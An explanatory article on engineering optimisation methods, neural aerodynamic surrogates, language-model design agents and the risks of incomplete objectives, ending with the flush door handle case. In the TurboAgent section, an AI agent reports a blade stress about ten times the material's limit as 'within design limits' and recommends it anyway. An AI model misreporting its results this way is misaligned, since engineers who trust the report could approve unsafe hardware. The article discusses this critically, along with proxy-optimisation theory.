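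Suppose one parent has a light rim and weak spokes, and another has a heavy rim and strong spokes. One offspring may combine the light rim with the strong spokes. Another may get the heavy rim and the weak spokes, and selection will probably remove it. Mixing works less well when features depend on each other, for example if the strong spokes only fit the heavy rim. Random changes are necessary because mixing can only rearrange existing features. If all 50 of the first wheels were aluminium, mixing alone could not produce a magnesium one.

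The method can escape a poor valley, since the designs are spread out and some changes are large. But simulating 50 wheels in each of 100 generations takes 5,000 simulations. At four hours per simulation, one computer would need more than two years. Fifty computers could do it in 17 days, because the wheels in a generation don't depend on one another and can be simulated at the same time. More variables usually require more wheels and more generations. *Adjoint-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with a Manifold Constraint Learned by Diffusion Models* (2025) describes evolutionary methods as robust and good at searching widely when the number of variables is moderate, but computationally infeasible when it is large.

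Peckham and colleagues found that some older methods are still in use, including genetic algorithms, the best-known kind of evolutionary search. Engineers have also used evolutionary search to design antennas and electronic circuits.

### Choosing the next simulation carefully

When each simulation takes a lot of computing time and there are only a few variables, it makes sense to choose the next design to simulate carefully. *Bayesian optimisation* chooses it using a statistical model of the score. For each design not yet simulated, the model gives a predicted score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

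The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar designs have similar scores. For example, a rear spoiler's angle might vary from 0° to 30°. Before any simulations, the model might predict a drag of 340 N, give or take 10 N. It might also assume that the correlation between the results at two angles d degrees apart is exp(−d²/100). That is 0.96 for angles 2° apart and 0.37 for angles 10° apart, so a simulation at 10° is much more informative about 12° than about 20°.

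Three simulations, with invented results, give a drag of 345 N at 0°, 335 N at 10° and 340 N at 20°. The best result so far, f_min, is 335 N. The most common rule for choosing the next angle is to pick the one with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new result would beat the best so far, counting any result that doesn't beat it as zero:

EI = (f_min − μ)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), with z = (f_min − μ)/σ

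Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The first term favours designs with low predicted drag, and the second favours designs whose predicted drag is uncertain. The table shows the results for three angles.

| Angle | Predicted drag, μ | Uncertainty, σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12° | 334.8 N | 1.8 N | 0.82 N |
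| 15° | 336.2 N | 3.1 N | 0.74 N |
| 30° | 341.0 N | 9.2 N | 1.42 N |

The rule picks 30°, although its predicted drag is the highest of the three, because predictions at that end of the range are so uncertain that a large improvement is still possible. Suppose the simulation at 30° gives a disappointing 352 N. The model now predicts high drag near that end, and the next choice is about 14°, between the two best results. A rule that always picked the lowest predicted drag would have stayed near 12° from the start and never tested 30°.

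All this relies on realistic estimates of the model's uncertainty. Air can suddenly separate from a surface at a certain angle, causing a jump in drag. A model that assumes drag changes gradually may understate the uncertainty on both sides of the jump.

The rule also steers the search toward the lowest score, even if that score is hard to achieve in a factory. On their test curve with three valleys, Christianson and Gramacy began with ten evaluations and used expected improvement to choose ten more. The new points gathered at the tip of the narrow valley near 0.55, which is slightly deeper than the broad one near 0.15. If the variable were a dimension of a car part, the broad valley might be the better choice, because a small manufacturing error would matter less there. Christianson and Gramacy propose scoring each design by the worst result within a chosen distance of it, which makes narrow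 valleys less attractive.

### Comparing the methods

The numbers in this table are rough guides, since a smooth problem needs far fewer simulations than an awkward one.

| Method | Number of variables | Number of simulations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search with adjoints | Up to thousands or more, all continuous | About two per step, for tens of steps | A local optimum, if the score is smooth |
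| Density method | Thousands to billions of cell densities | One or two per load case per step, often for hundreds of steps | A local optimum that depends on the starting point, filter and penalty |
| Evolutionary search | Usually up to dozens, including discrete choices | Often thousands | None within a limited budget |
| Bayesian optimisation | Usually up to about 20 | Tens to a few hundred | None within a limited budget |

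Engineers can combine the methods. An evolutionary search might choose the number of spokes and the material, and a gradient search could then refine each spoke's thickness. For more than about ten variables, Johnson and Edelman advise calculating exact gradients instead of estimating them from repeated simulations.

All four methods use only the score and constraints they are given. If these cover only a wheel's weight and strength, the search may return a wheel with no room for the brake, however long it runs.

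## Learned predictors, generative models and language-model agents

A neural network can serve as the surrogate in a search, other networks can propose the shapes, and language models can now run the design software from start to finish. These systems do work that a person or a simulator used to do, so it matters who or what still checks the result.

### Training a network to predict airflow

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one on cars, engineers simulate the airflow around hundreds or thousands of shapes and store each shape with its result. The computer then repeats four steps:

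1. It feeds one of the shapes into the network, often as a cloud of points on the car's surface.
2. The network outputs a prediction, such as the air pressure at each point.
3. The computer compares the prediction with the simulation and reduces the differences to one number, the *loss*.
4. Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for every weight, and the computer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

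Training the network is a gradient search in which the weights are the variables and the loss is the objective. Engineers then test the network on shapes they left out of the training data.

Some networks output only the drag coefficient, Cd. Others output the pressure and friction on the surface, or the speed of the air around the car, which helps engineers see where the drag comes from. The computer can add up the surface values to get the drag force:

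D = Σ (−pᵢ·nᵢ + τᵢ)·aᵢ

Each small patch i of the surface has area aᵢ, pressure pᵢ and friction τᵢ in the direction of the airflow. The number nᵢ is −1 for a patch facing straight ahead, +1 for one facing straight back and 0 for one facing sideways. Dividing D by ½ρAv² gives Cd.

Pressure on the nose pushes the car back and pressure on the tail pushes it forward, so drag is a small difference between large forces. If the two forces were 900 N and 600 N, overestimating the first by 2% would make the drag estimate 6% too high.

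*SHIFT-Truck* (Raut, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks on pickup trucks. Three had average pressure errors of 2–2.5% of the dynamic pressure (½ρv²) and predicted drag well. The fourth, NVIDIA's DoMINO, had a pressure error of about 5%, and its drag predictions were almost useless.

Researchers often measure this kind of success with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

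An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than using the average Cd for every vehicle. The three good networks scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for drag, and DoMINO scored 0.03.

### Where the training data come from

Two of the most widely used open datasets, DrivAerNet++ and DrivAerML, contain variants of the DrivAer, a standard reference car for aerodynamic research. The table combines figures from *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) with figures for trucks from Raut and colleagues.

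| Dataset | Simulations | Vehicles | Cells per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | 8,000 | Fastback, notchback and estate cars | About 24 million |
| DrivAerML | 500 | Notchback cars | About 160 million |
| SHIFT-Truck | 1,000 | Pickup trucks | About 100 million |

Another dataset, SHIFT-SUV, covers sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and had grown to about 4,000 simulations by the time of *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025).

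The 8,000 cars in DrivAerNet++ all come from changing 26 shape parameters of the reference car, so they vary less than one might expect from so many designs. DrivAerML uses 16 parameters. *DrivAerML* (2024) says that its variants resemble the design studies a carmaker would run for this type of car, and that their range of drag would be considered large in the industry.

The simulations also differ in quality. DrivAerNet++ uses a steady method that averages out turbulence, while DrivAerML uses one that simulates the larger eddies as they change over time. Raut and colleagues consider the steady method less reliable where air separates from the surface, as it does behind a car. A network trained on such simulations will reproduce their errors.

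Most of the computing goes into generating the training data. Each truck simulation took six hours on four H100 graphics processors, so all 1,000 simulations took 24,000 processor-hours. Training one network to predict the surface values took between 54 and 91 processor-hours. A company that wanted to compare only 50 trucks would use much less computing if it simulated them directly.

Carmakers can manage with less data if they need predictions for only one model of car. In *Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling using NVIDIA PhysicsNeMo on Mid-Sized SUV GM Dataset*, Keum, Raul and colleagues (2026) trained DoMINO on 102 variants of a General Motors SUV, all at 140 km/h. In their abstract they call the result "robust and accurate" but give no error figures.

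DoMINO's accuracy has varied widely in other tests. Its R² for drag was 0.97 to 0.98 in *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025), but 0.03 on the trucks. Raut and colleagues used its standard architecture and optimiser, while Keum and colleagues tuned its settings extensively. The GM version may well be better, but engineers still have to measure its error on their own cars.

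### Comparing the errors with the gains

*TripOptimizer* (Vatani, Elrefaie and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on DrivAerNet++ in a project by Audi and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On about 400 test cars, the network's average error was between 3 and 4 drag counts, and its largest was 19. The table compares these errors with possible improvements to a car with a Cd of 0.28.

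| Quantity | Drag counts |
|---|---|
| A 1% improvement | 2.8 |
| Average error of Vatani and colleagues' network | 3–4 |
| Average error of the best truck network | 5 |
| A 3% improvement | 8 |
| Worst error of Vatani and colleagues' network | 19 |
| A 10% improvement | 28 |

An error of 4 drag counts is small enough to find a 10% improvement but too large to reliably detect a 1% improvement. Much everyday design work seeks improvements between these two sizes. IBM Research's *Where the frontiers of high-speed racing and computing meet* says that cutting the drag of ordinary vehicles by "a few percentage points" can add up to meaningful fuel savings.

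Comparing the drag of similar shapes can be easier than predicting the drag coefficient (Cd) of a single shape, because errors that affect both shapes cancel out. Vatani and colleagues tested this by moving the roof or the rear bumper of one car by 8 cm in each direction.

| Change | Drag change in simulation | Drag change predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Roof raised | +5% | +4% |
| Roof lowered | −3% | −3% |
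| Bumper extended | −2% | −2% |
| Bumper shortened | +1% | +2% |

The network got the direction right all four times. But 8 cm is a big change to a roof, and four cases don't show how well it would rank changes of a few millimetres.

A high R² can also hide this problem. Vatani and colleagues report an R² of 0.93 and a root-mean-square error of 4.5 counts, which imply that the Cd values of the test cars had a standard deviation of about 17 counts. Late in a project, the Cd values of the remaining candidates might have a standard deviation of only 5 counts. With the same error, R² would fall to 0.19.

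For some decisions, a surrogate only has to rank the designs correctly. The Italian race car maker Dallara designed several versions of a rear diffuser, the part under the car that increases its grip, and evaluated them with CFD and IBM's surrogate. The same design scored best with both methods. CFD took several hours and the surrogate about 10 seconds.

IBM's network also receives data on how the surface points connect. The two sides of a thin wing can be millimetres apart and subject to opposite forces, and a network that receives only the points can easily confuse them. IBM and Dallara trained and tested the network on Dallara's simulations, so the tests don't measure its accuracy on other companies' cars.

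### Other speeds, other cars and the wind tunnel

Benchmarks usually test a network on vehicles much like those in its training data. In the SHIFT-Truck benchmark, the test trucks are as close to the training trucks as the training trucks are to one another. This is a fair test for a team that will keep designing similar trucks to run at the same speed, but it gives little evidence of how well the network would perform on other vehicles or at other speeds.

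Raut and colleagues therefore added harder tests. All the training simulations were at 140 km/h, and none of the four networks captured the effect of lowering the speed to between 100 and 130 km/h. All four also underestimated the drag of SUVs.

Even the way software stores a shape can affect a network's predictions. The team cut the number of faces in one truck's surface to a tenth of the original, which moved the surface by at most 7.6 mm and changed the drag by about one count. Some networks' predictions were more than ten times as sensitive to this change as others'.

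Nerrise and colleagues took five networks trained on DrivAerML and tested them on DrivAerNet++ without further training. The pressure errors, where 0 is perfect, ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 on the original cars and from 0.79 to 1.27 on the new ones. The network with the lowest error on the original cars had the highest on the new ones, so a ranking on one dataset can be a poor guide to the ranking on another.

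The datasets also come from different simulators, so the networks may not be to blame for all of this error. Nerrise and colleagues separate the two causes in a formula:

|error on new cars − error on similar old cars| ≤ L·d + δ

Here d measures how different the shapes are, L is how quickly the error can change with shape, and δ is the largest difference in error that changing the simulator and conditions can cause for the same shape. Adding more varied cars to the training data can reduce d but not δ, which might still be large.

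Further training on ten of the new simulations reduced the errors to about 0.20 to 0.28. But networks trained from scratch on the same ten did about as well, and across the whole study the pretrained networks did better in fewer than half of the comparisons. The further training also made the pretrained networks worse at their original task. One network's error on DrivAerML rose from 0.27 to 0.56, but only to 0.36 when the team kept some of the most relevant old simulations in the training.

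All these errors are measured against simulations, so they don't include the simulations' own errors. For the reference truck, Raut and colleagues' simulator gave a Cd 53 counts above the wind-tunnel measurement, ten times the best network's average error.

The simulator was more accurate for changes in drag than for total drag. When the team removed the mirrors or the airdam (a panel under the front bumper), the simulated change in drag was within 7 counts of the measured one. However, the team had used those same measurements to adjust the simulator's settings, so this was not an independent test.

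### Searching through a learned code

A surrogate needs someone or something to supply the shapes. A *generative model* produces them. TripOptimizer, the system that Vatani and colleagues built, does both, using a type of network called a variational autoencoder. It has three parts:

- The *encoder* compresses 50,000 points on a car's surface into a much shorter list of numbers, the code z.
- The *decoder* rebuilds the car from the code by predicting whether each point in space is inside or outside the body.
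- The *drag predictor* estimates Cd from the same code.

Vatani and colleagues trained the three parts together. In simplified form, the loss was:

loss = w₁ × (error in the shape) + w₂ × (error in Cd) + w₃ × (irregularity of the codes)

The last term makes similar codes produce similar cars. Without it, a code halfway between the codes for two good cars might produce a shapeless lump.

The code can then replace hand-picked design variables in a simple gradient search on the predicted drag:

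z_new = z − η·∂Cd/∂z

where η sets the size of the step. The trouble is that the search may reach codes unlike those of any training car, where the decoder may produce nonsense.

TripOptimizer tries to avoid this indirectly. The engineer chooses a target Cd, and the computer retrains only the last three layers of the encoder for 100 steps to minimise (predicted Cd − target)². The input is always the original car, but its code gradually shifts towards that of a car with less drag. Vatani and colleagues expect this method to keep the result more realistic, though they still plan to compare it with the simpler search.

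They tried it on two cars, aiming for 10% less drag, then simulated the resulting designs with more than 150 million cells, several times as many as in the training simulations.

| Car | Cd predicted by the network | Cd in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fastback | 0.289 → 0.258 | 0.280 → 0.249 |
| Estate | 0.249 → 0.228 | 0.261 → 0.236 |

The paper reports that simulations confirmed reductions of 11.8% and 9.6%, although its coefficients for the fastback give a reduction of 11.1%. The simulations are good evidence that the gains are not just errors in the network, but the same team ran them, and they are no substitute for a wind-tunnel test.

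The fastback came out with a smoother hood and a smaller wake behind the mirrors. The objective doesn't cover pedestrian safety, rear visibility or engine cooling, so engineers would have to consider these when turning the output into a proper digital model. The search also probably can't produce shapes very different from those allowed by the 26 shape parameters behind its training data.

*UniDrag*, a system presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, builds in more of these requirements. It keeps the car symmetric, leaves the wheels and windows unchanged, and keeps the surface smooth enough for a stamping press. Its developers report an average drag reduction of 13.7%, confirmed by full simulations, from moving the surface by only a few millimetres. This is surprising, because lowering a whole roof by 8 cm reduced drag by only 3% in Vatani and colleagues' test. One possible explanation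 is that the starting shapes had obvious flaws that a production car wouldn't have.

### A complete run by a language-model agent

A language-model agent can take written requirements and run all these tools in sequence. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to design compressor blades, which squeeze the incoming air in jet engines and gas turbines. In the full demonstration, which had six stages, the user asked for a compressor with an airflow of 15.2 kg per second, a pressure ratio of 1.62 and an efficiency of 0.88.

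1. **Planning.** A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, turned the request into a list of tasks. In another example the user forgot to specify the efficiency, and the agent asked for it.
2. **Candidates.** A generative model produced ten blades, each described by 21 variables such as angles, thicknesses and sweep.
3. **Prediction.** A surrogate estimated each blade's performance in milliseconds.
4. **Revision.** The optimiser could then change the blades. In the language-model version, the model proposes a set of values for the 21 variables, the computer creates random variations around it, and the surrogate scores them. The scores go back to the language model, which makes a new proposal.
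5. **Meshing and simulation.** Ordinary engineering software divided the space around each blade into cells and calculated the airflow. Another program calculated the stress in the spinning blade.
6. **Choice.** The agent compared the results, picked four blades, simulated them under more operating conditions and recommended one.

The generative model in the second stage is a *diffusion model*. During training, the computer adds random noise to the variables of known blades, and the network learns to predict that noise. To create a blade, the computer starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, with the required performance as an extra input to the network. Different starting noise gives different blades for the same requirements.

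The table shows the four finalists. The surge margin measures how far the compressor is from conditions in which the airflow breaks down.

| Blade | Airflow (kg/s) | Pressure ratio | Efficiency | Surge margin | Highest stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15.20 | 1.620 | 0.880 | None given | Below the material's yield strength |
| 2 | 15.23 | 1.607 | 0.879 | 2.90% | 14.4 GPa |
| 3 | 15.29 | 1.611 | 0.880 | 4.98% | 15.3 GPa |
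| 4 | 15.20 | 1.588 | 0.874 | 3.72% | 3.95 GPa |
| 9 | 15.35 | 1.617 | 0.875 | 5.65% | 10.6 GPa |

The agent recommended blade 9 for its wide surge margin and nearly correct pressure ratio. It described the stress of 10.6 gigapascals (GPa) as "within design limits for advanced compressor alloys". Strong titanium and nickel alloys begin to deform permanently at roughly 1 GPa, so a blade under ten times that stress would fail. The figure might instead come from a mistake in units or in the stress calculation. Either way, the agent should have stopped and reported a problem with all four finalists.

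Du and colleagues present this exchange as evidence that the agent can weigh aerodynamics, strength and stability together. They also say the workflow needs no explicit human intervention, although the user in this example typed three instructions, including which comparisons to make. A mechanical engineer reading the table would probably have noticed the stress immediately.

The airflow results are much stronger. The team generated and simulated 130 blades for a range of targets, and six simulations failed to converge. For the other 124, the R² between target and simulated values was 0.98 for airflow, 0.98 for pressure ratio and 0.92 for efficiency. The paper's reported success rate of about 95% is the share of simulations that converged, not the share of blades that met their targets.

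Evaluating the same 130 blades with the surrogate gave an R² above 0.99 for all three quantities. These values were too high, especially for efficiency. The generative model and the surrogate share a database, so gaps in it may cause some of the same errors in both.

In a separate test, the language-model optimiser beat an evolutionary search and a related method called particle swarm optimisation. It raised efficiency by 1.61% and the pressure ratio by 3.02%, but these gains are the surrogate's estimates. The language model also sets the weights of the goals and the penalties for breaking constraints, and the user may not realise it has made that judgement.

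The workflow takes about 30 minutes if enough simulations run in parallel, each on 30 processor cores. Du and colleagues compare this with several weeks for conventional design, but the 30 minutes doesn't include the time an engineer would need to investigate the stress figures.

### Agents that design cars

Mohamed Elrefaie and colleagues at MIT developed a set of car-design agents in 2025. Du and colleagues describe how the agents turn two-dimensional sketches into 3D vehicle models and analyse the models' aerodynamics. Jin, Yan and colleagues write in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design* (2025) that the agents find a 3D shape by retrieving a match from existing models. Retrieval provides a complete car to analyse, but the car may differ from what the designer drew.

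Jin and colleagues, at Hefei University of Technology in China, construct a new shape instead. Their agents research competing cars, create a realistic picture of a new one, generate views of it from other angles and combine them into a cloud of 3D points. A surrogate then predicts the drag. One picture can't show the back and underside of a car, which both affect drag, so the software has to make them up. The surrogate replaces CFD, so a mistake in the shape or the prediction could go unnoticed until later in the project.

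*AeroAgent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns text and pictures into 3D cars and uses a surrogate trained on about 50,000 simulations. It changes the shapes by free-form deformation and rejects any that break size regulations or the designer's styling limits. After the search, it runs full CFD simulations on only the best few designs.

Five rounds of changes reduced drag by an average of 2–12% across five classes of vehicle and required 50–80% fewer full simulations than the usual workflows. Liu and colleagues don't specify in their abstract whether the drag figures came from CFD or the surrogate. The source matters a great deal for the smallest reductions, because 2% of a Cd of 0.28 is less than 6 counts, which is not much more than a good surrogate's average error.

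Siemens researchers propose a more limited role for agents. *Automotive Engineering-Centric Agentic AI Workflow Framework* (Son, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps when a search for a suspension design fails. For example, the search may not find a design that meets a target for how the car rolls in corners and also fits in the available space. The agent looks up similar cases and suggests what to do next, such as moving a joint, restarting the search from another design or relaxing a limit. An engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion.

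Keeping an engineer involved is especially important when the agent suggests relaxing a limit, because the limit may exist for a reason missing from the agent's records. Son and colleagues call their work a vision for industry and don't claim to have validated autonomous engineering.

Language models can do very well when software can score their designs automatically. Du and colleagues cite work in which language models with additional reinforcement learning outperformed human experts on RocketBench, a platform for rocket-design tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding attempts that score well, so it helps less with requirements that nobody has quantified.

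### Prometheus

The largest investment in automated engineering has gone to Prometheus, a start-up that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos runs with the physicist Vik Bajaj. It had raised about $14.5 billion by November 2026, according to *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. Investors valued it at $41 billion in June. Observer reported that month that the company had not yet shipped a product, and in November it still had no public release date.

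Bezos made his most specific claim at a Semafor event on 17 November. He said Prometheus's system takes 12 hours to design analogue chips, radio equipment and valves that used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. Blue Origin, his rocket company, is testing the system privately on two projects. Neither article mentions an independent test of the claim.

Prometheus combines neural surrogates, simulation software and engineering agents. Because manufacturers guard their data closely, it generates much of its training data with its own simulator. This gives it plenty of examples, but they will contain any errors the simulator makes.

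In one internal trial, an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter used a single prompt to ask the system to redesign it. The system compared several layouts and chose two rotors turning in opposite directions on the same axis, much like the real helicopter. This layout is sensible, but the real design has been public for years and may have been in the training data. A valve or radio that nobody had designed before would be a better test, if someone outside the company built it and measured its performance.

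## Requirements that the stated objective leaves out

However fast a search runs, it can only use the requirements that someone has given it. The argument that the missing ones are in danger has four premises:

1. A product has many requirements. A car has to be economical, but it also has to protect people in a crash, stay quiet, keep its engine cool and let a mechanic reach the headlights.
2. Engineers write only some of these requirements into the objective and the constraints.
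3. Some of the unwritten requirements compete with the score. Crash protection adds weight, for example, and moving more weight takes more fuel.
4. A strong search finds these trades and makes them, because each one improves the score.

If all four are true, the search will tend to push the competing requirements to the worst level that its limits allow.

Few engineers would dispute the first two premises. The third is true of some requirements but not others. Paint colour doesn't affect fuel consumption, so changing it wouldn't improve the search's result. A lighter car wears its tyres more slowly, so a search for low consumption may improve tyre life even though nobody asked for it. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how strong the search is. People who design by hand often leave a little extra material, which can cover requirements that nobody listed, but an optimiser that minimises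 weight tends to remove it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a well-known short description of this problem in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. This doesn't always happen, because a variable with no link to the score, such as paint colour, could end up anywhere. Variables go to extremes when physics or a shared budget ties them to something included in the score.

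### A strut sized by strength alone

Suppose an engineer needs a solid round steel bar, one metre long, to carry a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a small car. Pins hold the bar at both ends, so the ends can turn freely. The steel starts to deform permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa), or 250 newtons per square millimetre. The engineer asks the computer for the lightest bar that is strong enough:

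minimise mass, subject to load ÷ area ≤ 250 N/mm²

The resulting area is 10,000 ÷ 250 = 40 mm², which gives a bar 7.1 mm thick with a mass of 314 grams.

This bar could just take a pull of 10 kN. But the load here is a push, and a long, thin bar under a push bows sideways and folds long before the steel reaches its strength limit. The load at which this happens comes from a formula that Leonhard Euler published in the 18th century:

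P = π²·E·I / L²

E is the stiffness of steel, about 210,000 N/mm², and L is the bar's length. I measures how well the cross-section resists bending. For a solid round bar it equals the area squared divided by 4π, which is 127 mm⁴ here. The bar therefore buckles at about 264 N, roughly the weight of an eight-year-old child and less than 3% of the load it was supposed to hold.

The table follows the search from a thicker bar down to its answer.

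| Diameter | Mass | Load at the strength limit | Load at which the bar buckles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 2.47 kg | 78.5 kN | 16.3 kN |
| 15 mm | 1.39 kg | 44.2 kN | 5.2 kN |
| 10 mm | 0.62 kg | 19.6 kN | 1.0 kN |
| 7.1 mm | 0.31 kg | 10.0 kN | 0.26 kN |

Halving the area halves the strength but cuts the buckling load to a quarter. Somewhere between 20 mm and 15 mm the bar can no longer do its job, but the score improves in every row and does not reflect the failure.

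The search's arithmetic is right and the bar meets every written requirement, so an engineer who checked both would approve it. The requirements left out buckling, and adding a constraint for it fixes the strut. Aage and colleagues also left buckling out of their airliner wing, but they knew about the omission and listed it.

### A theorem about unmentioned attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the argument into mathematics. They describe the world by a list of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, for which more is always better. For a car, these might be fuel economy, crash strength, quietness and ease of repair. The model has four other ingredients:

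- The *true value* U(s) rises with every attribute.
- The *resource limit* is C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute i has a *floor* bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- The *score* rises with each attribute that the designers have mentioned and ignores the others. At least one attribute goes unmentioned.

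Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a final design, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its floor. To prove it, suppose the search has settled on a car with crash strength above the floor. Reducing that strength slightly would free some weight or money that could be used to improve fuel economy and raise the score, so the search could not have settled.

The final design could still be acceptable if the floor is high enough. The second theorem gives a condition under which the design is unacceptable. For any level of value u, the set of designs that are within the resource limit and worth at least u must be *compact*. Roughly, this means that any change, if it goes far enough, either exceeds the resource limit or lowers the design's worth below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the search then pushes the design's worth below any chosen level, provided that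 the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. They also prove that without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how much depends on these assumptions. In one of his examples, a design's true value is the sum of two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The score counts only x, so the search ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. If x and y both started at 3, the true value has fallen from 6. If they both started at 2, it has risen slightly from 4, because the floor at zero limits the loss in y to 2, while x gains about 2.25.

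Compactness can also fail harmlessly. In another of Neth's examples, y is worth twice as much as x and costs the same. A search that counts only y still finds the best design, because the best choice is to put everything into y.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strict, since it requires that things can get worse without limit. An incomplete score can still produce a useless car, which is worth nothing but isn't infinitely bad. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the score starts above its floor, and that any design with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the starting design. Carmakers can check this more easily because they usually start from an existing car. Crash strength, for example, meets the condition because no fuel saving would make up for a body that collapses in a crash.

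These results describe where a search ends up but not how quickly it gets there, so the early gains can be real. The engineer with the 20 mm bar could have made it about 2 mm thinner and had a lighter strut that still worked, assuming a perfectly straight bar and no safety margin.

### A car with only one goal

If fuel consumption is the only objective for a whole car, the search drives the drag coefficient, frontal area, rolling resistance coefficient and mass to their lower limits. If those limits allowed a mass of 600 kg and a frontal area of 1.2 m², the force on the example car at 110 km/h would fall from 477 N to 241 N, even with the same drag coefficient. A car that small has room for one person lying down. Students build vehicles like this for fuel economy contests, but families don't use them for everyday trips such as taking children to school.

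Many other things disappear along with the seats:

| Requirement | What the search takes away |
|---|---|
| Crash strength | Door beams, thick pillars and crumple zones, which add mass |
| Visibility | Door mirrors, which add drag, and tall windows, which add frontal area |
| Repair | Bolted joints and access panels, where one bonded shell would be lighter |
| Cooling | The grille opening, which adds drag |
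| Quietness | Sound insulation and thick glass, which add mass |
| Stability in side wind | Weight, which helps a car hold its course in a gust |

A search for lower drag would remove a car's door mirrors without fitting cameras in their place, unless the problem statement required that the driver be able to see behind the car. Audi's engineers had to meet that requirement when they replaced the mirrors on a prototype of the e-tron electric SUV with cameras, which lowered the drag coefficient from 0.28 to 0.27 and added about 5 km of range.

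Even the aerodynamics team has more than one goal. In Edmunds' *Improving Aerodynamics to Boost Fuel Economy*, Doug Frasher, a design chief at Volvo, lists drag, lift, noise and the way a crosswind steers the car. A change that lowers drag can make any of the other three worse.

No carmaker would run the search like this. Regulations cover several of these requirements, and carmakers employ specialists to handle the others. Engineers are more likely to miss a requirement that involves an unusual situation or that no department is responsible for. Two recent cases from the car industry illustrate this, although neither concerns a design made by AI alone.

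### Flush door handles

A flush door handle sits level with the car's body, which slightly reduces drag. On many models, a motor pushes the handle out when the driver approaches, and an electric latch opens the door. But if a crash cuts the power, the handle may stay in and leave rescuers with nothing to pull. People inside can also be unable to open the door if it normally opens with an electric button and they can't find the mechanical release.

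GMT8Press' *MIIT* (2025) quotes experts who say test data show that hidden door handles have a negligible effect on a car's total drag. Wei Jianjun, the chairman of the Chinese carmaker Great Wall Motor, also calls the contribution "negligible" and says the handles are heavy, noisy and badly sealed, according to ArenaEV's *China moves to ban hidden car door handles over safety fears*. Neither source gives a figure for the drag saving. By Audi's rule of thumb, each drag count saved adds about half a kilometre of range, so even a saving of five counts would add only about 2.5 km to a range of more than 400 km.

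These handles add so little range that reducing drag was probably not the main reason for fitting them. Many buyers think they look high-tech, and salespeople promote them for saving range. The case therefore fits the argument only loosely, because carmakers were pursuing style at least as much as efficiency. Still, both goals leave out the requirements that suffered, such as opening the door without power. Smaller requirements suffered too, and ArenaEV reports that Chinese complaints about automated handles pinching children's fingers rose 132% in 2024.

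The accident figures are harder to interpret. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* cites Chinese data in which accidents caused by door handle failures rose 47% in 2024, with hidden handles responsible for 82% of them, but these are percentages without the number of accidents. In Chengdu in October 2025, rescuers couldn't open the doors of a burning Xiaomi SU7 Ultra, and the driver died. ETV Bharat's *China Bans Flush Door Handles In Cars* (2026) notes that he was reportedly under the influence of alcohol, which may explain the crash but not why the doors wouldn't open.

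In the United States, the main concern is whether people can get out of the car. In September 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced an investigation of about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars, then looked into about 179,000 Model 3s, according to China Daily's *Concealed door handle ban to boost safety* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 15 deaths in Tesla crashes where the doors wouldn't open, though some of those people might have died even if the doors had opened.

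In July 2026 NHTSA rejected the request to investigate the Model 3's interior manual release for a defect. It found no sign of a likely defect and preferred to consider a new rule. Kovac (2026) explains in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that US rules cover locks, latches and hinges but not where an emergency release should be or how clearly it should be labelled, so the written requirements had the same gap as the design. NHTSA has started gathering evidence for a rule, but a lawyer for a safety group told Kovac that some vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years.

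China acted faster, and in August 2026 Tesla announced a recall of nearly 3 million cars there because the doors may be hard to open after a crash. *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the recall as the largest in the country's history. *US safety regulators probe Tesla Model Y door handle entrapment reports* (Wiredesk, 2026) puts the number at 2,975,910 and reports that XPeng recalled about 264,000 cars, and that Xiaomi and Leapmotor also issued recalls.

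A mandatory Chinese standard, GB 48001-2026, turns the missing requirement into measurable constraints:

- Every door except the tailgate needs a mechanical handle on the outside and another on the inside.
- The outside handle must leave a space of at least 60 × 20 × 25 mm for a hand and withstand a force of 500 N.
- The doors must open mechanically in a test without power and after a crash test.
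- The inside handle must be in plain view, on the door or within 300 mm of its edge, with a permanent label.

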